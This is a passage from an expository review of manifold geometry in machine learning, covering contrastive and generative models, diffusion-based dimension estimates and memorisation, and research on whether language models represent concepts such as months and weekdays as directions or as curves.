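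w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate scores 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic scores 0.855. Training for agreement between partners therefore favours linear coordinates, and the Gaussian target keeps them uncorrelated and equally spread. The guarantee weakens gradually if training meets its goals only approximately.

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. If a world has independent factors, the same distribution in both views and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only when the factors are Gaussian. The sphere in the earlier theorem is not a counterexample, because coordinates on a sphere are not independent. This is a serious restriction for curved features. For example, camera directions spaced evenly around an aeroplane are not Gaussian, and they surround a hole that a Gaussian cloud does not have.

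### What contrastive learning inherited

Contrastive learning inherited the objective of manifold learning, which is to keep neighbours together without letting everything collapse. Unlike most of the older algorithms, it also learns a function that places new inputs. But it does not generally produce coordinates that a person can interpret. The aeroplane network had only three outputs, and the researchers knew the camera positions, so they could plot the cylinder and label its directions. Modern representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the theorems guarantee recovery of the factors only up to a rotation. If a rotation by 45 degrees mixes position with brightness, both learned coordinates change whenever either factor does.

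Zimmermann and colleagues showed that contrastive learning with a different measure of similarity can recover the individual factors, up to their order and sign, but this requires some knowledge of how the data arose. In unbounded spaces, when the method's assumptions did not match the data, the average correlation between true and recovered factors fell to between 44% and 60%.

A network may not need readable coordinates. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in a rotated copy of the true factors gives the same best actions at the same cost, provided the costs don't depend on the rotation. Someone trying to understand the network still has to find which directions or curves correspond to which factors.

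## Do generative models learn the data manifold?

Generative models produce images, whereas a contrastive network only turns an image into a list of numbers. The best generative models produce pictures that people mistake for photographs. Almost every point in pixel space looks like static, so these models must have learned something about where photographs lie. They could still have learned much less than the data manifold, such as only the positions of their training images.

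### Codes and decoders

An autoencoder has two parts. An encoder *f* compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder *g* turns the code back into an image. Training minimises the average of

‖x − g(f(x))‖²

If each code has 32 numbers, the decoder's images lie on a surface of at most 32 dimensions, and changing the code gradually changes the image gradually. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014, have no encoder. A generator turns random codes into images and trains against a classifier that learns to tell its images from real ones.

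Tripathi, Lipton and Nguyen (2018), in *Correction by Projection*, treated the images a GAN can produce as the manifold of clean images. To denoise an image, they searched for the GAN input whose output was closest to it. This worked better than BM3D, a standard denoising method.

In both kinds of model the designer chooses the length of the code, so the low dimension of the result isn't learned from the data. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, also point out that an autoencoder can reconstruct every real image perfectly without identifying the manifold. For example, photographs of a car from all sides lie along a loop. If each code has two numbers, the codes can form a loop in the plane, but the decoder also accepts codes from the middle of that loop, where its output may not look like a car. If each code has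 one number, no continuous encoder can give every view its own code, because a loop doesn't fit into a line without overlapping itself. GANs have a related problem, because a continuous generator whose codes come from one connected cloud can't produce a manifold with several separate pieces.

### Distances between codes

Equal steps between codes don't always change the image by equal amounts. If *J* is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, a small step dz changes the image by J dz, and the squared length of that change is

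dzᵀ JᵀJ dz

We can measure the length of a path on the decoder's surface by adding up the lengths of many small changes along it. The shortest path between two images may therefore look curved when we plot its codes.

Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, computed such paths for variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose training keeps the codes close to a normal distribution. On a saddle-shaped surface, the shortest path between two distant points was about 35% shorter than the path produced by a straight line between their codes. On photographs of faces and house numbers, the two paths hardly differed. Using shortest paths to group faces by hair colour and by whether the mouth is open raised the grouping score only from 0.764 to 0.778. Shao and colleagues concluded that the learned surfaces have almost no curvature of their own, although they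 can still bend through pixel space, like a rolled-up sheet of paper.

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, found a much larger benefit from curved distances. When they clustered the codes of handwritten zeros, ones and twos, accuracy rose from 78% with straight-line distances to 94% with shortest paths. For fives, sixes and nines it rose from 65% to 81%. But their distance also includes a term that depends on the decoder's estimate of its own error. They designed that estimate to increase with distance from the training codes, because an ordinary network gave arbitrary values far from them. This lengthens paths through empty regions, so groups of digits with a gap between them end up farther apart. The improvement may come mostly from this information about where the data are. If so, it doesn't conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding of nearly flat surfaces.

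### How a diffusion model finds its way back

Diffusion models, which underlie many current image generators, don't require anyone to choose a dimension. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x₀, giving a noisy image *x*, and the network learns to predict x₀ with the smallest possible squared error. The best prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have produced *x*, weighted by their probability. It satisfies

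E[x₀|x] = x + σ² ∇log p_σ(x)

where p_σ is the density of noisy images. The gradient on the right, known as the score, points in the direction in which noisy images become more common fastest.

The identity has a short proof. The density p_σ(x) is a sum of bell curves proportional to exp(−‖x − x₀‖²/2σ²), one for each possible clean image x₀. Differentiating one of these curves with respect to x multiplies it by (x₀ − x)/σ². Summing the derivatives and dividing by p_σ(x) gives the average of (x₀ − x)/σ² given x, so the score equals (E[x₀|x] − x)/σ². To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves part of the way towards its prediction of the clean image, while σ gradually falls.

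Suppose the clean data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, and their positions follow a bell curve of standard deviation 1. At the point (a, h) the score is

(−a/(1 + σ²), −h/σ²)

and the best prediction is (a/(1 + σ²), 0), which is always on the line. The table follows a point at a = 1 whose height above the line equals σ.

| σ | Noisy point | Prediction | Angle between the correction and the perpendicular |
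|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 27° |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0) | 6° |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.01) | (0.9999, 0) | 0.6° |

With a lot of noise, the correction also pulls the point towards the middle of the data, but with little noise it points almost straight back to the line. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved the same for curved manifolds. As the noise vanishes, the score at any point near the manifold turns towards the closest point on it, provided that the data cover the manifold smoothly and without gaps.

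The score also grows without limit. At height σ its vertical part is 1/σ, which is 100 in the last row of the table. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite a proof that this happens when the data have fewer dimensions than the space around them, but not when the dimensions are equal. In practice, people stop the process just before the noise reaches zero, so the images lie very near the manifold but not exactly on it. Latent diffusion models reduce the problem by compressing images with an autoencoder and running the diffusion on the codes. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, the score was much better behaved with codes of 256 numbers than with the 3,072 numbers of the raw images.

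### Counting dimensions with the score

As in the estimates by Kiani and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension is the number of pixels minus the number of directions that the scores near an image span. Stanczuk and colleagues count these directions by making many slightly noisy copies of the image, collecting the score at each copy, and applying a singular value decomposition (a close relative of PCA) to the scores. In the plane, all the scores are nearly vertical, so they span one direction and the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1.

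The method did well on data of known dimension, including a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions of its space and artificial images of blurred spots:

| Data | True dimension | Diffusion model | Nearest neighbours | Probabilistic PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere in 100 dimensions | 50 | 51 | 36 | 51 |
| Winding curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Blurred spots | 10 | 12 | 9 | 136 |
| Blurred spots | 100 | 98 | 40 | 985 |
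| Handwritten digits | unknown | 152 | 14 | 706 |

For the digits, the estimate ranged from 66 for ones to 152 for nines. To check these estimates, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 numbers per code and levelled off around 152. This is good evidence that 14 is too low, but weaker evidence for 152, because a real autoencoder may need more numbers than the manifold has dimensions. Their estimation method also takes the largest estimate over many images, which can push the result up. Kiani and colleagues estimated at most 120 for any digit.

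### Should the network predict the image or the noise?

If clean images have few dimensions and noise has many, a network of limited size should find clean images easier to predict. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, used this argument to challenge a common design. They mix an image *x* with noise ε in the proportions

z = t x + (1 − t) ε

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. Given *z* and *t*, anyone who knows *x* can calculate ε, and the reverse. Most diffusion models predict the noise or the difference x − ε, called the velocity, and Li and He argue that they should predict *x*.

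In a small test, they placed two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained networks with 256 units per layer. Only the network that predicted clean data worked. They then trained transformers on ImageNet, cutting each image into 256 patches and representing each patch inside the network with 768 numbers. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between generated and real images, which is lower for better models.

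| The network predicts | 64 × 64 images, 48 numbers per patch | 256 × 256 images, 768 numbers per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3.55 | 8.62 |
| Velocity | 3.46 | 96.53 |
| Noise | 3.63 | 372.38 |

The choice made little difference with small patches but a very large difference with big ones. Changing the noise level or the loss weighting didn't fix the other two designs. With some improvements to the transformer, predicting clean images gave an FID of 4.37 at 256 × 256 and 4.82 at 1,024 × 1,024, where each patch has 12,288 numbers.

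This is strong evidence that clean images are easier to compress than noise, but the result doesn't require a curved manifold. The data in the small test lie on a flat plane. In the transformer, the last step is a linear map from 768 numbers to a patch, so every 12,288-number patch it can produce lies in a flat space of at most 768 dimensions. Real patches come close to such a space because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A flat space of that size can capture only a sixteenth of the variance of noise. Li and He also found that passing each 768-number patch through a linear layer with 32 to 512 outputs improved the FID by up to about 1.3, which suggests that the patches lie close to a flat space of even lower dimension.

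There is also an engineering explanation. To get the velocity from a predicted image, the algorithm computes (x − z)/(1 − t), which takes the noise directly from the input *z*, so the network doesn't have to carry it through its layers. Older networks that predict noise successfully often have long connections from early to late layers, which also let the noise bypass the narrow parts. A better test of the manifold argument would use data such as the winding curve, which has one dimension but doesn't fit in a small flat space.

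### Memorisation as missing dimensions

A model can also produce perfect images by copying its training set. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) describes copying in terms of dimension. Around an exact copy, the model can't vary the image, so the manifold it has learned has dimension 0 there. A model may also repeat the layout of a training image while varying the colours, in which case the learned manifold has some dimensions, but fewer than the data manifold.

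The learned dimension can be low because the model has overfitted, in which case more training data should help, or because the true dimension is low. For example, if the same picture appears many times in the data, even a perfect model will reproduce it, and the remedy is to remove the duplicates. Ross and colleagues illustrate both cases with 100 training points drawn from a circle and its centre. One point was isolated on a sparse part of the circle, and the model produced near-copies of it with an estimated dimension of about 0, although the true dimension there is 1. The model also copied the centre, where the true dimension is 0.

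On CIFAR-10, memorised images usually had a lower estimated dimension than other generated images, but the ranges overlapped because plain images with simple backgrounds also have low dimension. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, 86 training images known to be memorised had lower estimates than most of 4,251 other images. Some estimates for this model can be negative, so they are mainly useful for ranking images.

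The best detector of memorisation in Stable Diffusion was a simpler quantity than estimated dimension, namely how much the caption changes the model's correction. Ross and colleagues argue that this quantity also reflects dimension, but it could work just because memorised captions have unusually strong effects. The dimension estimate has the advantage of working without a caption. When Ross and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the words most responsible for copying, choosing those words by estimated dimension worked about as well as choosing them by the simpler quantity.

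### Why don't diffusion models copy everything?

The denoising identity implies that a network fitting its training data perfectly would generate only copies of the training images. If those are the only possible clean images, the best prediction is a weighted average of them, and at low noise nearly all the weight goes to the one closest to the noisy input.

This limits what we can conclude from theorems about diffusion models. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Pidstrigach that if the error in the learned score stays below some fixed bound, the model's images fill the same set as the data. But if the network has learned the score of the training set, they fill only the finite set of training images. The condition is also hard to meet, because the true score grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero, so the relative error has to keep shrinking too.

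Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested when diffusion models stop copying their training images. They trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs, then had both networks in each pair generate an image from the same noise. Networks trained on up to 100 photographs each produced copies. With 100,000 each, the two networks generated nearly the same new face, which resembled nothing in either training set. They had therefore learned almost the same function, though both could be wrong in the same way. A hundred thousand photographs are far too few to cover even a ten-dimensional manifold with a fine grid, so much of what the networks learned must have come from their own biases.

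Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined which small variations of a noisy face image the network preserves and which it suppresses. The preserved variations looked like waves running along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas. The researchers suggest that networks favour such patterns whether or not they suit the data, and that these patterns happen to suit photographs.

Two further experiments support this view. In one, each image showed a single disc, and the images varied in the disc's horizontal and vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. These images form a curved five-dimensional manifold, and at low noise the best network would preserve only the five tangent directions. After training on 100,000 images, the network preserved those five directions but also some wave patterns, which grew in number as the noise fell. These patterns look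 like extra tangent directions, so a dimension estimate from such a network could be too high, especially at the low noise levels where the theorem of Stanczuk and colleagues applies.

In the other experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. This leaves all distances between images unchanged, so the manifold keeps the same dimension, curvature and topology, but the network did substantially worse. The geometry of the data therefore can't explain the network's success by itself. The network also has to suit the arrangement of the pixels.

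The wave patterns may be specific to some architectures. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence for them in convolutional networks but finds that transformers don't appear to share this bias. Transformers also generate good images, so they presumably have other biases that suit photographs.

### From good images to a usable manifold

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that diffusion models and some GANs generate better images than many other models because they can represent low-dimensional data. They do generate better images, but differences in architecture and training could also explain this. A more direct test is to change an existing model to account for the manifold and see whether it improves. *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (2022) tried two such changes, and neither consistently improved results.

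Image quality is also a weak test of what a model has learned. FID compares only the averages and covariances of features that an image classifier computes, and these can be the same for a loop and a solid cloud. A model that copied a large training set would also score well. A model that generates new and varied images may still have learned more than the manifold. If its training photographs are grainy, it will learn to produce grain, which has many dimensions. *MAD* (2025) changes how the model generates images so that the images move towards a low-dimensional structure and lose this noise.

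The experiments show that a trained diffusion model contains useful local information. For a slightly noisy image, it gives a good estimate of the closest clean one, along with the approximate tangent directions and how many there are. To get coordinates, which the model doesn't provide, researchers would have to join the tangent spaces of neighbouring images into charts, check how the charts connect around loops and holes, and work out what each coordinate means. They would also need to test the procedure on images whose manifold they know, such as the test sets that Koulakis and Seibold built.

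The work above concerns the data manifold, but researchers could also train a diffusion model on a language model's activations. If 50 concepts each had their own circle, as in the earlier example, the diffusion model might give the correct estimate of 50 dimensions, whereas neighbour-based methods would probably underestimate the number. But researchers could not tell from the tangent space alone which direction changes the weekday, because the 50 tangent directions at any activation could be rotated among themselves without changing that space.

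## Are concepts in language models stored as directions or as curves?

Interpretability researchers usually look for single directions in activation space that each correspond to one concept, rather than for shapes. Olah also moved toward this approach. In the May 2025 Hacker News discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, Olah said that the linear representation hypothesis and circuits (networks of concepts connected by weights) had worked better than topology. Olah added that linear representations don't necessarily conflict with the manifold hypothesis.

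The case for directions began with word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Li and colleagues later showed that a language model trained on games of Othello represents the state of the board. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the model should do so with directions. The evidence at the time suggested otherwise, but Nanda then found the directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described this exchange as perhaps the strongest evidence for the hypothesis up to then. The successful prediction is a reason to place some trust in the hypothesis, but other researchers have since found concepts that don't fit on a single direction.

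### Families of curve detectors

The first examples came from image networks. A curved line in a photograph can face any way, so its orientation is a point on a circle. The image classifiers that Cammarata and colleagues studied represent curves with about ten neurons, each of which responds to a limited range of orientations. A network could instead store the angle in one neuron, or its sine and cosine in two.

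In the same 2023 notes, Olah and Josh Batson tested whether a network would divide a circle in this way by itself. They placed many features at equal spacing around a circle. Each data point had a random angle θ and strength *m*, and the feature at angle φ had the value

m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if φ was close enough to θ for the cosine to be positive, and 0 otherwise. The length scale ℓ controls how finely the features distinguish angles. If ℓ = 0.2, for instance, a data point activates only the features within 18 degrees of it. A small network with a ReLU output then had to compress these features and reconstruct them.

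The network broke the circle into discrete units, which Olah and Batson called "emergent discretization". They suggested that this may be what researchers mean by "features". They also called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the discretization at the smallest length scale was a failure of training.

### Circles for modular addition

According to Engels and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that small networks trained on modular addition had circular representations of the numbers when they generalised well. Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues then worked out how such networks compute with these circles.

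One method works like a clock. With a modulus of 12, the number *n* sits at an angle of 30*n* degrees. To add 10 and 5, the network combines 300 degrees with 150 degrees, which gives 450 degrees. This is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 3. It can add the angles by multiplying coordinates, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The calculation requires both coordinates of each number, so it makes sense to treat the circle as a unit. But these networks learned only modular addition, and a model trained on ordinary text might not use circles.

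### When do two coordinates make one feature?

Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first needed a rule for deciding when a two-dimensional cloud of points is a single feature and when it is just two separate features plotted together. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet one of two conditions:

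- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The data are a mixture, in which *b* is zero for some of the inputs and nonzero for the others. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other (if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0) and because a straight line meets it in at most two points. The seven weekdays are less clear, because a line can pass through two of the seven points, so *b* could be zero for two sevenths of the inputs. Engels and colleagues therefore score how close a feature comes to meeting each condition.

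Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find candidates. An SAE is penalised for using several dictionary entries at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many entries that point in similar directions. They grouped the entries by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results with PCA. In GPT-2, they had already noticed circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century by eye. When they scored 1,000 groups, weekdays ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape was more like a cone.

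They found few other features they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

### Changing the day inside the model

Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
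| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't calculate with them.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the first five principal components of the activations on the day or month token. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended on the angle.

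At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane worked nearly as well as the fitted circle, averaging −2.01 against the circle's −2.58. These figures are the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. At layer 6, the fitted circle had no effect (0.03), while the SAE's plane still gave −2.32. This suggests that the SAE had found something more stable than a shape fitted to one set of questions.

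These experiments are good evidence that later layers can identify the day in the question from the circle alone, but weaker evidence about how the model does the addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, which also represents months in a circle, works out which month is six months after August by ordinary addition. It computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

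### A curve can still be linear

Olah replied to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's July 2024 notes. Olah conceded that the team's earlier definition of a linear representation had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim much more important, and it requires two things:

- **Composition as addition.** The network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
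- **Intensity as scaling.** A feature that is present more strongly has the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

A circle of weekdays can meet both requirements. If Tuesday is a point on the circle, a stronger "Tuesday" lies farther out on the same ray from the origin, and changing the day means changing the angle. The rays form a shape that shrinks to zero as the feature fades, which fits the cone that Engels and colleagues saw. If a network instead stored the month as the length of one vector, with January at length 1 and February at length 2, doubling the January vector would turn it into February. That representation would not be linear, even though it uses only one direction.

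On this view, most of the evidence for directions still holds. A probe for "Tuesday" finds the ray for Tuesday, and adding a vector along that ray makes the text more about Tuesday, whether or not the ray belongs to a circle. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense. Olah wrote that if a network broke the two rules, much of interpretability would go "back to the drawing board", including the question of how to read a network's weights.

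Olah suggested using continuity to decide when to call a set of rays one feature, for example by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Mistral. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

### Distance along a curve

A circle fits in two dimensions, but the curves in language models extend into more. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that the apparent circles also wave up and down. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern for months.

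One possible reason is that bending lets later layers compute more functions of position with a linear readout. Suppose a network stores a year's position in the century, *z*, from 0 to 1, on a straight line. A linear readout can only rise or fall with *z*, so it can't peak in the 1950s. If the network adds *z*² as a second coordinate, the line becomes a curve, and the linear readout 4*z* − 4*z*² is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

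Modell and colleagues also proved that such a curve can preserve the distances between a concept's values, however much it bends. They assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance *d* between them, as some smooth decreasing function g(d²). For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two activations is then

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Every short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for any path.

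They tested this by estimating distances along the curves with a nearest-neighbour graph. For dates in an OpenAI embedding model, the estimates matched distances around the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. Colours fitted a colour wheel less well. In GPT-2, recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. A scale based on log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, fitted much better than even spacing, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

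The result for years is less convincing than the correlation suggests, because Modell and colleagues proposed the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. The method also requires guessing the right distances in advance, which would be difficult for a concept like emotion. The researchers often had to remove false links from the graph by hand, and Isomap has the same weakness.

### Why months form a loop

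Nothing in the spelling of "January" places it next to "February", so a model must learn the order of the months from how people use the words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the loop from how often words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word *i*, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words *i* and *j* appear close together. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec approximately factorise the table

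Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry in the table is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 if they do so twice that often. The principal components of the embeddings are the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that change only in scale when multiplied by the table.

Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so that every entry can be written C(d), where *d* is the number of months from one to the other. If we multiply the table by a wave that repeats once a year, we get

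Σⱼ C(j − m) cos(2πj/12) = cos(2πm/12) · Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12)

The sine terms cancel because C(d) = C(−d), so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave is also an eigenvector, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

Waves that repeat two or three times a year are also eigenvectors, and they produce the ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that C(d) falls roughly exponentially with the interval. For one typical rate of decline, their formula gives the first three waves amplitudes of 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. A two-dimensional plot therefore shows mainly the circle, and the ripples appear in later components. By the same argument, a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, should form an open curve with ripples, like the one Gurnee and colleagues found in their study of line breaks.

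The loop can arise from how months appear with other words, even without data on how they appear with each other. Karkada and colleagues erased every month–month entry from a table of word co-occurrences in English Wikipedia, and embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still placed the months in order around a circle. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than with others. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

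*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords occur near each other stays roughly the same if we shift both chords by the same interval or systematically swap major and minor. Assuming exact symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the table of these frequencies. Under this assumption, the theory predicts two interleaved circles for the major and minor chords, and the predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the real embeddings. For stars and other objects in the sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation in three dimensions. Storan and colleagues found the predicted patterns in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. Embeddings trained on four astronomy books matched the true positions much more loosely, with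 an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

These proofs cover word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. A language model also adjusts its activations to the context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the activations for the months become more circular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain how. It does explain why GPT-2 could have circles that it can't use for calculation, since even a model that only records which words occur together will produce circles.

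### Building a curve from one-dimensional features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the stricter view that language models build their representations from one-dimensional features. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary, and that the strength of each direction can be recovered from the sum. They prove that this dictionary is essentially unique if the features combine freely enough. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must use at least twice as many entries as this one to represent some texts.

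A second theorem shows that SAEs too small to hold every feature recover the most common features first, given the right sparsity, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. This contradicts the common belief that SAE features are unstable and keep splitting into narrower ones. Peng and colleagues tested the theorem on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

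The theory also offers an explanation for curves. Peng and colleagues picked twelve month-related entries from their largest SAE and measured how strongly each of the 366 dates of the year activated them. They recovered the curve of dates from these strengths alone, without using the entries' directions. They did the same for colours with eight colour-related entries.

In a simple example of how this can happen, each of the twelve months has its own feature direction, perpendicular to all the others. If each month activated only its own feature, all the months would be equally far apart and there would be no loop. If each month instead activates its own feature at strength 1 and both neighbouring months' features at strength 0.5, the squared distance is 1 between adjacent months, 2.5 between months two apart and 3 between all others. These distances depend only on how far apart the months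 are in the year, so the earlier argument about waves applies, and the months form a circle in the first two principal components.

Peng and colleagues chose the entries by inspection, so their result shows that correlated one-dimensional features can produce a curve, but not that these features are the more basic description. Another of their findings makes that idea more plausible. For features that detect the first letters of a word, the median cosine similarity between directions fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,000 entries to 0.008 in the largest one. Correlated features also tended to be perpendicular in the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), although some merged into one. Mackey and colleagues found further evidence for directions, since the linear part of an activation carried most of the readable content in one model.

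### What would tell the two descriptions apart?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one feature. In the example with twelve perpendicular months, the features are not independent, and neighbouring ones are active together. Under their definition, Engels and colleagues would tend to count the whole group as one irreducible feature, whereas Peng and colleagues would count twelve. Continuity doesn't settle the question, because a date late in January could activate both the January and February features and land between them.

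Retraining the SAE would be a better test. The entries *u*, −*u*, *v* and −*v* from the earlier example still reproduce a flat circle after any rotation in its plane, so their positions around it are arbitrary. (The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no small set of entries can cancel out, as *u* and −*u* do.) SAEs trained on different data should therefore place their entries at different points around the circle if the circle is the basic unit, and at the same points if the months are separate features.

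The matches that Peng and colleagues report can't show whether concepts are stored as directions or as curves, because they count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Four entries spaced evenly around a circle are 90 degrees apart, so after any rotation each is within 45 degrees of one of the original four. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so all four would count as matches. The test needs a stricter threshold and a concept with many intermediate values, such as colour or age. Weekdays would be a poor choice because their activations already cluster at seven points.

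Researchers could also compare how much information each description needs. The 2023 Anthropic notes proposed measuring the total information needed to store a dictionary and the strengths of its entries, and on artificial data this measure identified the true number of features. For dates, one description would store an angle and an intensity, while the other would store which month features are active and how strongly. The better description would need less information for the same reconstruction error.

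Researchers could test how the model treats these features by adding the vectors for January and July to the same activation. If the months are separate, perpendicular features, later layers could still read both. If the months lie on a flat circle, the two vectors are opposite and cancel. The vectors for April and October also cancel, so later layers could not distinguish the two pairs. A smaller ripple in the curve that repeats twice a year could preserve the difference, because it has one sign in both January and July and the other sign in both April and October. The test would therefore have to include the curve's smaller components as well as the circle visible in a two-dimensional plot.

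## Do models compute with the curves found in their activations?

A model can have a curve in its activations without using it. GPT-2, for example, has loops of weekdays and months but can't calculate with them.

Feucht and colleagues found no sign that Llama 3.1 8B uses its circle of twelve months to add a number of months to a month, though it does the calculation well. The model does the sum in layer 18, at the last token of the question. At that token, the circle for the answer's month can't be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. Copying in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with the months question's total, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were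 exactly 100 too high. The model does the addition with other circles, including one with a period of 10, on which 4 and 14 share a position.

### What a causal test has to show

Researchers can test whether a model uses the few dimensions that contain a curve by deleting them. If the model uses them, this should hurt its performance on the task more than deleting the same number of random dimensions. Researchers can also replace one value on the curve with another, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays and months.

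Neither test shows that the model uses the curve's shape, because both would still succeed if the model used only one direction within those dimensions. To show that it uses the shape, researchers have to find an operation in the model that would not work on a straight line, or show that interventions along a line work less well than interventions along the curve.

### Counting characters

The most detailed evidence that a model uses a curve comes from a study of how it predicts line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such text has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. It receives only tokens, so it has to work out the length of the line from them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped a collection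 of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain, so the line should break.

The character count comes mostly from attention heads, components that copy a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Near the start of a line, each counting head puts most of its weight on the last line break. Later in the line, it spreads the weight over recent tokens. This pattern gives a rough token count, which the head converts to characters at about four per token, correcting for unusually long or short ones. Each first-layer head's output lies almost along a straight ray, but the sum of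 several heads' outputs forms a curve. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

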